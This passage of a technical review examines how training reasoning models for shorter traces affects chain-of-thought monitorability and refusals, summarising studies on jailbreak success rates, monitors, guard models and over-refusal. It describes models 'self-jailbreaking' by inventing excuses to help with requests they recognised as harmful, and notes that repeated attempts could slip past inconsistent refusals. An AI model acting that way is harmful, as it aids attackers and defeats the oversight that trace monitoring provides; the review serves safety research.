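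*λ* = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer gains or loses reward in proportion to *λ*, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. Longer wrong answers also lose reward, but shorter ones gain none.

The three methods used the same 2,223 mathematics problems and the same training setup, so differences between them should come from the length rewards. However, the main results compare each trained model with its original version, so they also include any effect of the mathematics training.

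The researchers tested monitorability by adding a user's opinions to requests for advice and misleading remarks to medical questions. A monitor read only the trace and judged whether the addition had changed the answer. The trained models mostly acknowledged these influences about as often as the original models did. Where monitorability fell, it fell most in the models whose traces had shrunk most relative to the original's, so a model could write longer traces than another and still be much harder to monitor.

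The result from Lewis-Lim and colleagues is more consistent with the two-week experiment than it first appears. In that experiment, disclosure rose as traces were shortened to about 15% of their original length, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues found little change until compression became very heavy. They also used different tasks and a stricter measure, which deducts points for the monitor's false alarms. Neither result supports the concern that all length pressure makes traces less open.

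Results were worse on their other measure, faithfulness, which is how much reading a model's trace helps another model predict the first model's answer to a similar question. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it, the score is 33%, because the trace adds 10 of the 30 missing points. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and method. For Olmo3-7B, L1 training shortened traces by about 70% and lowered the score from 38.4% to 21%. But the Kimi penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

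Most of the losses came from models answering the same question less consistently across attempts, which no trace can make up for. In a diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. In its traces, it still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

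If refusals become less consistent in the same way, a model might refuse a borderline harmful request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so an attacker could get an answer by repeating the request. The HarmBench comparison by Zeng and colleagues couldn't have shown this inconsistency because it used one greedy response per prompt.

OpenAI reports that models become easier to monitor as they think for longer, and warns that limits on reasoning length could reduce monitorability by giving models an incentive to reason less. OpenAI made a different comparison from the two-week experiment, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. OpenAI mainly varied the reasoning effort of models it had already trained, while the length penalty in the two-week experiment changed the models' weights. A trained model may well disclose more at high effort than at low effort, and training with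 a penalty may still teach it to disclose more in a shorter trace. In the two-week experiment, both the original and the penalized models disclosed most at an intermediate length, so whether shortening a model's traces increases or decreases disclosure could depend on how long they were to begin with.

OpenAI's comparison of model sizes suggests that a developer could make reasoning easier to monitor by running a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. This would slightly reduce capability and require some extra computation. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped monitoring, especially at low effort, and helped more when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply than when it saw only the reply. A developer could therefore keep traces short by default and ask follow-up questions only when an answer looks suspicious.

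## Fine-tuning on short reasoning traces

LCPO and length penalties reward a model for traces it writes itself. Short-trace fine-tuning instead gives the model short traces to imitate, so the developer decides what they contain. Short mathematics traces contain no refusals, but the developer can also supply short traces in which a model considers a harmful request and refuses it. Models fine-tuned on about 1,000 such traces resisted jailbreaks about as well as models fine-tuned on long ones.

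### From long traces to short ones

A model first writes long reasoning traces for problems with known answers, and the developer discards the traces that reach a wrong answer. The developer then either keeps only the shortest correct trace for each problem or has a program or another model shorten the traces. The last step is supervised fine-tuning on the resulting short traces.

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) shortened traces by deleting individual tokens. A small language model, LLMLingua-2, rates the importance of each token. It was trained on text in which GPT-4 had marked the important tokens, and it tends to rate equations above connecting words such as "so" and "since". At a compression ratio of 0.6, the method keeps the 60% of tokens with the highest ratings. One shortened trace, for a word problem about ages, includes "Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21".

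For each training example, the researchers drew a ratio at random from 0.5 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and inserted it after the question. Training then minimizes

−Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *γ*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

where *x* is the question, *γ* is the ratio, and *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the shortened trace and answer. Because *γ* is part of the input, the model learns to write more tersely when the number is lower, and a user can change it afterwards. The ratio therefore acts as a length budget, but a relative one. A ratio of 0.5 asks for about 100 tokens on a problem that would normally take 200.

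On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally wrote 213 tokens and scored 86.2%. After fine-tuning, it wrote 113 tokens and scored 78.2% at a ratio of 0.5. Asking the original model to halve its words cut the length by only 11%, and cutting off its output at about half length lowered its score to 7.0%. The fine-tuned model followed ratios of 0.5 and above well, but a version also trained on 0.3 and 0.4 followed those two much less closely. All the training problems were mathematics, and Xia and colleagues tested ordinary chat models with traces of a few hundred tokens, not reasoning models with long traces.

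TokenSkip would be useful for studying refusals because its compression ratio can be set to 1. At that setting, the model has had the extra training but still writes full-length traces. Comparing it with the original model shows the effect of the training, and comparing it with the same model at a ratio of 0.5 shows the effect of compression. On GSM8K, the training made almost no difference to accuracy (86.7% against 86.2%), while compression lowered it by 8.5 points. Zeng and colleagues report only one HarmBench figure for TokenSkip, so the two effects can't be separated there.

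### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows at least occasionally. If a model complies with a jailbreak in every attempt, a safety reward has no refusal to strengthen. Fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because the model learns from supplied examples, not from responses it generates during training. A single example of a refusal raises the probability of that refusal, even if the model would never have produced it.

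The disadvantage is that fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in the example, including its mistakes, without testing whether the model reaches good answers with its new, shorter traces. It also tends to change the weights more when the example is text to which the model assigns low probability, such as another model's prose or a trace with half its words missing. TokenSkip starts from the model's own traces, which should limit this effect, but its deletions still produce sentences the model would rarely write.

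Unlike L1's reward, fine-tuning also has no term for length, so the model gets its brevity only from the examples.

### Short traces that end in a refusal

If all the fine-tuning examples are mathematics, any effect on refusals is a side effect. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, warns that compressing traces may pass on or even amplify a model's safety weaknesses, and that work on efficiency often overlooks this risk. Safety data can affect refusals directly, because the model sees harmful requests and copies a way of handling them.

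Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared several kinds of safety data on four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They combined 200 harmful questions from HarmBench with 20 jailbreak templates and collected safe responses in different styles. Each training set had 1,000 of these responses, plus 100 harmless questions with ordinary answers to limit over-refusal. The styles were:

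- **Long, unguided:** DeepSeek-R1 responded with its default prompt.
- **Long, guided:** DeepSeek-R1 had instructions to assess the risks first, refuse at once if the request broke the rules, and not look for other ways to comply.
- **Short:** GPT-4o had instructions to consider possible harm but keep its reasoning "short and precise".
- **Template:** GPT-4o checked the request against eight categories of harm, one by one.
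- **No trace:** an empty trace came before a fixed sentence of refusal.

The test used 50 harmful questions from AdvBench in three forms: direct requests, persuasive rewordings, and jailbreaks generated by PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly revises the prompt based on the target's responses. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. To measure over-refusal, they used 150 harmless questions from XSTest, many of which sound harmful. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three forms, and the second is the percentage of harmless questions the model refused.

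| Safety data | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 / 0.8 | 60.0 / 2.6 | 60.0 / 2.7 | 52.0 / 2.0 |
| Long, unguided | 38.0 / 2.7 | 36.0 / 1.3 | 58.0 / 2.7 | 31.3 / 0.7 |
| Long, guided | 6.7 / 6.7 | 6.0 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 10.7 | 3.3 / 7.3 |
| Short | 7.3 / 12.0 | 6.0 / 6.7 | 12.7 / 6.0 | 1.3 / 2.7 |
| Template | 4.0 / 10.7 | 7.3 / 6.0 | 2.7 / 14.7 | 2.7 / 6.0 |
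| No trace | 63.3 / 10.0 | 34.7 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 4.0 | 26.7 / 3.3 |

Averaged over the four models, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on guided long traces, 6.8% after short traces and 4.2% after templates. Each average covers 600 responses. If the responses were independent, the 1.1-point gap between short and guided long traces would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so short traces are unlikely to be more than about 4 points worse. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same 50 questions recur throughout. On PAIR, the hardest of the three forms, the averages were 13.0% for guided long traces and 13.5% for short ones.

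All three kinds of data raised over-refusal, from about 2% to between 7% and 9% on average. These figures may slightly understate the problem, since the 100 harmless training questions also came from XSTest. Without those questions in training, the 7-billion-parameter model resisted nearly every attack but refused up to 54.7% of the harmless test questions.

### What the traces contain

DeepSeek-R1 generated both kinds of long trace, but attacks succeeded 41% of the time after training on unguided traces and 6% after training on guided ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to a pattern they call weak vacillation, in which the model rejects the harmful request but hesitates over harmless-looking parts of the prompt, for example over whether it should still play the character that a jailbreak assigns to it.

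The filter that selected safe responses didn't remove these traces. Their share of the data doubled, from 33% to 66%, because the filter removed so many others. The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on sets of 250 examples. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation brought no improvement, but removing weak vacillation too lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

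This suggests that short traces may do well partly because they leave out the hesitation. However, GPT-4o wrote the short traces and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long ones, so the two sets differ in writer and instructions as well as length. Changing the writer made a bigger difference than changing the length. For the 7-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded 7.3% of the time after training on short traces from GPT-4o and 14.7% after short traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With guided long traces, the figures were 6.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cleaner test would have one model write the long traces and then shorten them.

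Training without a trace gave the most erratic results. The fixed refusal did not make the 7-billion-parameter model safer on average, but it made Qwen3-14B safer than any other data did. It also damaged other abilities, with Qwen3-14B's score on a programming test falling from 63.9% to 25.9% and the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 falling from 92.2% to 52.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safe decisions need at least a little reasoning. That fits the results for three of the models but not Qwen3-14B. Qwen3 models come with a mode that turns reasoning off, so Qwen3-14B's earlier training may have included more empty traces than the other three models' did.

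### Guard models that reason in one sentence

A guard model is a separate model that labels requests or responses as harmful. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran the cleaner comparison in *Safety Through Reasoning*, using guard models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning traces that averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens, and condensed them to fixed lengths of 1 to 10 sentences. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each length. They also trained a "dual" model on examples with and without traces, so it can respond with or without a trace on request.

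Performance was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The last two columns below are from tests where the guard model must apply a policy it hasn't seen before.

| Guard model | Standard safety tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Full trace | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
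| One sentence, about 15 tokens | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| Dual model, trace off | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 |
| Dual model, trace on | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 |

One-sentence traces worked as well as full traces on the standard tests, but the dual model also did as well with no trace, so longer reasoning has little room to improve results on those tests. CoSA is more demanding because its policies can permit things that safety training usually forbids, such as slurs in a game. On CoSA, the one-sentence model kept less than a third of the advantage that full traces had over no trace. The CoSA score also fell, from 0.848 to 0.810, when the researchers cut the traces in a different training set to one sentence. Longer reasoning seems to help a guard model most when the rules are unfamiliar.

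Labeling harm is also easier than resisting a jailbreak while answering. A guard model can treat a jailbreak's instructions as text to assess, but an answering model receives them as instructions for its own response. A guard model also only produces a label, so it can't recognize a request as harmful and then help with it anyway, as answering models often do. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* analyzes responses to 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak queries, and attributes nearly 80% of the unsafe responses to traces in which the model first identified the risk and later overrode that judgment.

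One sentence of reasoning may therefore be enough to identify a harmful request but not enough to stop the model from answering it. A shorter trace could also help the model refuse, because it leaves less room to reverse a correct first judgment. Tests on guard models can't settle this, because guard models don't answer requests.

### A guard model with and without length control

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, ran something close to the controlled comparison that is missing for budget-trained models. Their guard model considers the user's intent, assigns one of four labels from "completely unharmful" to "completely harmful", and rewrites borderline requests into safer ones. They fine-tuned it on about 163,000 examples and then applied GRPO with five rewards, including one for brevity. Outputs stayed between 200 and 300 tokens with the brevity reward but grew to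 between 500 and 550 without it.

However, the researchers report only output lengths for the run without length control, and all their safety scores for the finished models come from runs with it. Even if safety scores were available for both, comparing them would provide little evidence about the reasoning traces, because four-fifths of the length reward depended on the length of the rewritten request, and the total output includes that rewrite as well as the reasoning.

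They do report safety before and after the whole reinforcement learning stage. In 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which combined 50 questions with five attacks and four protected models, successes rose from 28 to 36 with the 1.5-billion-parameter guard model and from 46 to 54 with the 3-billion-parameter one. Each rise is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The smaller model's F1 score for detecting harmful prompts rose from 92.7 to 97.0 out of 100. Because the stage introduced all five rewards at once, neither change can be attributed to the length reward.

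### Safety training that shortens reasoning

The influence can also run the other way, as with the STAR-1 safety data that more than halved Qwen3-8B's traces on GPQA. STAR-1 contains only 1,000 examples, and other safety methods shortened the traces as well. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* gives these figures for Qwen3-8B, with the success rate of attacks averaged over five tests:

| Safety training | Tokens on GPQA | Accuracy on GPQA | Successful attacks |
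|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,554 | 57.3% | 41.7% |
| STAR-1 | 3,449 | 57.3% | 16.2% |
| SafePath | 4,869 | 55.6% | 24.9% |
| SafeChain | 5,105 | 52.3% | 42.3% |
| Safety Recomposition | 5,213 | 56.8% | 11.5% |
| Safety Backtrack | 6,540 | 54.3% | 11.5% |

STAR-1 shortened the traces most, yet accuracy on GPQA didn't change. The safety examples probably have far shorter traces than the model normally writes on hard science questions, and the model seems to have copied some of that brevity. On AIME, its accuracy fell by about 6 points, though its traces shrank by only 17%.

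Very little training can shorten reasoning traces. SafePath trains a model for 20 steps to begin every trace with the same eight-token phrase about considering safety first. After this training, traces on GPQA were 36% shorter.

After fine-tuning on either SafeChain or Safety Recomposition, Qwen3-8B used about 5,100 to 5,200 tokens on GPQA, but 42.3% of attacks succeeded after SafeChain and 11.5% after Safety Recomposition. SafeChain consists of 40,000 responses that a classifier labeled safe, while Safety Recomposition rewrites the steps where the model's reasoning led it away from refusing. The contents of the data mattered much more for safety than trace length. On Qwen3-32B, SafeChain lengthened GPQA traces from 5,151 to 5,589 tokens and again hardly changed the attack success rate.

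These lengths come from science questions, and trace length may have changed differently on harmful prompts. Still, plotting safety against average trace length across released models would mix these cases together. If many of the short-reasoning models had trained on data like STAR-1, short reasoning would look safe even though the safety came from the data.

### Short by habit and short on request

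The guided long traces, short traces and templates that Zhang and colleagues used have the same basic structure: an analysis of the request, a check against a policy and a decision about how to respond. The long traces mostly add more guesses about the user's motives, such as curiosity. These guesses rarely change the decision, so a short trace can contain all the reasoning needed for a refusal.

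L1's training on mathematics gave it no signal about which steps to keep when a request is harmful. We therefore can't infer whether L1 keeps a policy check from the success of traces written specifically to include one.

The prompts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also set no budget, so a model that had learned to refuse briefly could still reason for longer about a confusing jailbreak, which a model that obeys a 100-token budget can't do. Developers could combine the two approaches by adding short refusals to the training data with a different budget in each prompt, but they would then have to test whether the model still refuses when the budget is too small for the reasoning it learned to do before refusing.

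## How extra training and shorter reasoning could each change refusals

L1's training contained no harmful requests, yet L1 gave about 10 percentage points fewer safe responses than Qwen3-8B. Further training on harmless problems may weaken refusals regardless of how long the reasoning is. Alternatively, shorter reasoning may leave out deliberation that would have led to a refusal. Studies of other models provide some support for both explanations, but for direct requests like those in HarmBench, the effect of further training currently fits the evidence better.

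### Harmless training that weakens refusals

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that had been trained to reason on subjects such as mathematics, science and code. They gave the models all 313 StrongREJECT requests, without jailbreaks, and fixed the reasoning trace at 500 tokens. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% of the time after it.

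GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. This low threshold applied both before and after training, so it doesn't explain the gap, but it makes these rates hard to compare with L1's.

In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the trace contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which the model generates an innocent reason to help. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details, a model might assume in its trace that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defenses. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already labeled the request harmful in its trace. When the researchers asked directly whether each request was safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The training had evidently made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests,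 even though they could still recognize them.

Yong and Bach looked for the cause inside s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. They told the original Qwen model to comply with some questions and refuse others, then defined a "compliance" direction from the difference in its internal activations. They built a second direction for perceived harmfulness similarly. At the last token of a harmful prompt, the original Qwen model scored strongly negative on compliance and s1.1-7B scored strongly positive. The trace could not have caused this difference, because s1.1-7B had not yet started writing it.

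The reasoning trace then made the problem worse. In 102 hand-checked cases, the researchers measured both directions before and after a self-jailbreaking sentence. They also had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuses, then measured again.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten | −0.2 | +0.1 |

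Everything before the sentence was identical, so this is good evidence that the excuses themselves pushed the model toward helping. Artificially raising perceived harmfulness after such a sentence also brought back some refusals.

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the Qwen model, adding 50 safety examples from STAR-1 to the original 1,000. Harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and on WildJailbreak from 90.7% to 19.7%. In about 37% of the retrained model's safe responses, the reasoning trace still contained self-jailbreaking, but the model refused anyway.

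The before-and-after comparison changes reasoning length as well as weights, because the starting models wrote no reasoning trace. The trace grew from nothing to 500 tokens and safety fell, the opposite of what one would expect if shorter reasoning were the problem. Shorter reasoning could still be the cause, since 500 tokens is a tight limit for models that often write thousands. The compliance measurement partly addresses this objection, at least for s1.1-7B.

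### Distilled models with thinking switched off

If a model refuses less often after extra training, even when it writes no reasoning trace, the change must be in its weights. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared models before and after distillation on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, both with a trace ("slow" mode) and without one ("fast" mode). They concluded that distillation generally degraded safety in both modes.

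The largest drop in safety they describe is in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Under an attack that ended each prompt with text imitating the start of a compliant trace, the share of AdvBench requests that produced unsafe output rose from 7.9% before distillation to 58.6% after it.

Distillation made two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, more resistant to this attack, but brought little improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Some of the starting models were only pretrained, so they had little safety training to lose. These results are too mixed to support the researchers' phrase "systematic degradation", but the losses in fast mode are hard to explain by a lack of deliberation.

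Their scoring also affects comparisons between the two modes. A response counted as unsafe if either the trace or the answer was unsafe, which gives slow mode two chances to fail. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's unsafe-response rate was 15.6% in slow mode and 8.8% in fast mode. The slow-mode rate was 11.5% when only final answers were counted, so about three-fifths of the gap came from unsafe traces followed by safe answers.

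### Whether LCPO does the same damage

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. LCPO instead reinforces the model's own outputs, and this seems to disturb other abilities less.

*RL's Razor* (2025) explains the difference by how far training moves a model from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be written as

KL = Σ *π*₀(*y*) · log(*π*₀(*y*) / *π*(*y*))

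where *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives output *y* and *π*(*y*) is the trained model's probability. The researchers trained models on science questions with four methods. Two of these learned from the model's own outputs, and they reached the same performance with a much smaller divergence. One of them simply trained on the correct answers the model had produced, so the benefit doesn't depend on penalizing wrong ones. The divergence on the new task also predicted how much the model forgot.

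*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that GRPO moved models less than supervised training did and hurt their other abilities less. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

A small divergence also doesn't guarantee that refusals survive. Suppose a model refuses 70% of the time before training and 60% after. Counting only whether it refuses or complies, the divergence is

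0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.022

which is tiny. A model could stay very close to its starting point by this measure and still lose as many refusals as L1 did. And both studies measured divergence on the tasks they studied, not on harmful requests.

Direct tests of safety after this kind of training are more relevant. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) covers Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics or programming with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and concludes that this training maintains safety guardrails. Three of its six main pairs start from models with instruction training. The other three are weaker tests because they start from models without it, which probably refused less to begin with. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) is more cautious and treats greater susceptibility to jailbreaks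 as one of the method's main risks.

One model in Yong and Bach's set, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, resembles L1 fairly closely. It was trained with reinforcement learning on about 47,000 mathematics problems, apparently including some from the DeepScaleR collection that L1 also used, and it too showed self-jailbreaking. The paper lists its starting model only as "Qwen3", which could mean the chat model or the plain pretrained one. If it was the pretrained one, the model had few refusals to lose. A second model, from Nvidia, also had reinforcement learning, but only after distillation, so its low safety could come from the distillation.

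LCPO may also change a model more than ordinary mathematics training does. Its length term affects training even on problems the model always solves or always fails, and it rewards lengths the model would rarely produce otherwise. The general findings on reinforcement learning are therefore only mildly reassuring about L1.

This explanation would fit the pattern across L1's three sizes. The two smaller models descend from DeepSeek's distilled models, so distillation may already have removed most of the refusals that length training could have weakened. Qwen3-8B, the starting point for the largest model, had more refusals to lose.

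### Safety reasoning in refusals and harmful answers

Missing deliberation can be the cause only if a model needs some amount of reasoning about safety before it refuses. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B by splitting each trace into sentences, identifying those about safety, and calculating their share of the tokens. They used SORRY-Bench, with and without attacks, and StrataSword, a set of jailbreaks at three levels of complexity.

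| Prompts | Average trace, in tokens | Safety share in refusals | Safety share in jailbroken responses | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 36.8% | 17.6% | 34% |
| SORRY-Bench, with attacks | 743 | 27.9% | 15.7% | 50% |
| StrataSword, level 1 | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| StrataSword, level 2 | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| StrataSword, level 3 | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

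Refusals contained a larger share of safety reasoning in every row. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that more safety reasoning helps a model refuse.

The effect could just as easily run the other way, with the decision to refuse or help shaping the rest of the trace. Once a model decides to refuse, it has little to write about except its reasons, whereas a model that decides to help fills the trace with plans. Both traces might begin with the same two sentences about harm and differ only after the decision. Differences between prompts could also matter, since an obviously harmful request gives the model more to object to and is easier to refuse.

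A higher share of safety reasoning also doesn't always mean more of it. A 200-token refusal trace with 36.8% safety reasoning would contain about 74 tokens of it, while a 1,000-token trace with 17.6% would contain 176. The published lengths combine refusals and jailbroken responses, so readers can't tell which had more in total. The table also shows that traces got longer and attacks succeeded more often from one StrataSword level to the next. This correlation doesn't establish that longer reasoning made attacks more successful either, since the harder prompts could explain both.

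Wei and colleagues support their interpretation with a simplified mathematical model. They treat a prompt as an average of one harmful concept and *k* harmless ones. The harmful concept has a weight of 1/(*k* + 1), which shrinks as an attacker adds harmless concepts. Each step of safety reasoning labels one concept as harmful or not, and they prove that the number of steps needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to *k*. If real models worked this way, a fixed length budget would fail first on attacks with the most harmless concepts. But the proof relies on an idealized account of how language models learn from their context.

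They also trained models to match their safety reasoning to the complexity of the request. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 68.7% to 5.6%. But the training directly rewarded refusing harmful requests, so the extra reasoning may have contributed little. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-8B. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 34.7%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 35.0%, so much of the gain apparently came from refusing more often overall.

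### How early the model decides

Ri and colleagues also tested directly whether the trace changes the decision to refuse. They ran Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless ones. A vote among four guard models determined whether each final answer counted as a refusal.

They first trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse or comply, using its internal state at the first token of the trace. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliant response, was between 0.84 and 0.95; guessing would give 0.5. The text of that first token predicted the outcome far less well.

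A classifier could predict refusals early by learning which prompts a model usually ends up refusing, even if the model needs its reasoning trace to decide. So its success doesn't prove that the model had already decided. Similarly, an arithmetic question determines its answer, but a model may still need to work it out.

The researchers therefore sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and generated eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the eight answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that were refusals. A unanimous set scores 0, and a seven-to-one split, the smallest possible disagreement, scores 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.44. The average was below 0.2 even when they kept only the first fifth of the trace, so more than half of the sets were unanimous.

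Unanimous answers after a cut could differ from the answer the full trace would have produced, so it helps to compare overall rates separately. As Ri and colleagues let the models use more of their traces, three of the four, including Qwen3-8B, tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, broadly in line with its effort-level results. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

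Cutting Qwen3-8B's reasoning short without changing its weights tended to make it refuse more, whereas training made L1 refuse less. This counts somewhat against the idea that L1 refuses less because it thinks less. The comparison isn't exact, since the prompts were mostly jailbreaks and a cut trace differs from a complete short one.

Switching thinking off also left most decisions unchanged. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

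L1 wrote fewer words of self-correction at short budgets, which would matter for refusals if reconsidering often changed the decision. Ri and colleagues looked for sentences where a trace turned from helping toward refusing or the reverse, and found them in 15% to 34% of traces. They then generated 100 answers from the trace cut off just before each turn and 100 from the trace cut off just after it. For 71% to 92% of the turns, the two sets of answers did not differ significantly. The remaining turns usually moved the answers in the direction of the new sentence, so real reconsideration occurs, but rarely.

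### When the first sentence decides

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) found a larger role for the trace. They gave four models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five traces for each prompt, and generated five answers from each trace. A judge scored compliance from 0 to 1. If the trace influences the outcome, answers that share a trace should vary less than answers that share only a prompt.

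| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop would occur even if the trace had no effect on the answer. If one answer in 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation across all 25 is 0.20, but the average standard deviation within the five groups is only 0.08. Stronger evidence that the trace affects the answer comes from prompts where some traces led almost always to refusal and others almost always to compliance, since chance would rarely produce that pattern.

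Yamaguchi and colleagues examined 32 such prompts for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of a reasoning trace and had the model write the rest ten times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The researchers suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its function, though the two models also differ in size.

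Small differences in how a reasoning trace began could determine whether the model complied. On a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the trace began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 when it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The same openings had similar effects in the distilled Qwen model.

These findings are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. All of a model's traces lead to the same outcome for most prompts, but for a minority the outcome depends on the trace, and in at least one distilled model it depends most on the trace's first sentence. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose their 32 prompts because the trace determined the outcome, so their results don't show how common such prompts are.

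Because a trace's opening matters to whether the model refuses, length training could also reduce refusals by changing how traces begin. Mathematics training rewards traces that start solving the problem immediately, and a short budget leaves little room for an introduction. If L1 learned to begin with "I need to figure out how to" instead of noting that a user was asking, it could refuse less at every budget. Nobody appears to have compared L1's opening sentences with those of its starting model, although this would require only the traces.

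### Requests that take longer to recognize

If a model usually decides whether to refuse in the first fifth of its trace, L1's traces on HarmBench were long enough for that decision. A fifth of Qwen3-8B's average trace on HarmBench is about 136 tokens, and L1-Max still averaged 505. Shorter reasoning is therefore a poor explanation for a 10-point loss, though a budget of 100 tokens might be too short for the decision.

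Requests with hidden harm are the main exception. When the harmful aim is scattered through a long text, the model may need much of its trace to piece it together, and gpt-oss did far worse on such requests at low effort. Ri and colleagues' prompts were often disguised, but they didn't require the model to collect pieces from thousands of tokens of unrelated material, so their results don't show that a short budget is safe for such requests.

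A shorter trace could also prevent some harmful answers. In Yong and Bach's example, the ethical problem appears in the fifth and sixth sentences of s1.1-7B's trace, and most of the excuses for answering come later. A budget that ended the trace after the sixth sentence might have preserved the refusal. Shortening could therefore make a model safer on direct requests and less safe on scattered ones, so an average over both might show no change.

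### What each explanation predicts

The table below gives the expected results if only one explanation holds. The last column assumes that the length reward taught L1 a habit, such as a different opening, that persists when it reasons for longer. If several causes contribute, the results will fall in between, so the loss might shrink at long budgets without disappearing.

The "long budget" row compares the budget-trained model with its starting model when both write traces of similar length. The last row compares the budget-trained model only with itself. When thinking is off, both models should be judged only on their final answers. The control run provides evidence about missing deliberation only if its traces on harmful requests stay about as long as the starting model's.

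| Test | Extra training weakened refusals | Short traces omit needed deliberation | Length reward taught a lasting habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss persist at a long budget? | Yes | No, or much less | Yes |
| Does it appear with thinking off? | Yes | No, since neither model can deliberate | Probably not, if the habit lies in the trace |
| Does it appear in a matched control run? | Yes | No | No |
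| Does it reverse when the budget is raised? | No | Yes, most clearly for scattered requests | No |

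## Experiments that separate length from extra training

The four tests in the table above work best as parts of one experiment. A researcher would give the same harmful prompts to the starting model, the model from a matched control run and the budget-trained model, and collect responses from each at several trace lengths. The researcher could then estimate how much of any safety loss comes from each of three sources: the extra training, the length reward and shorter reasoning.

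### Building the models

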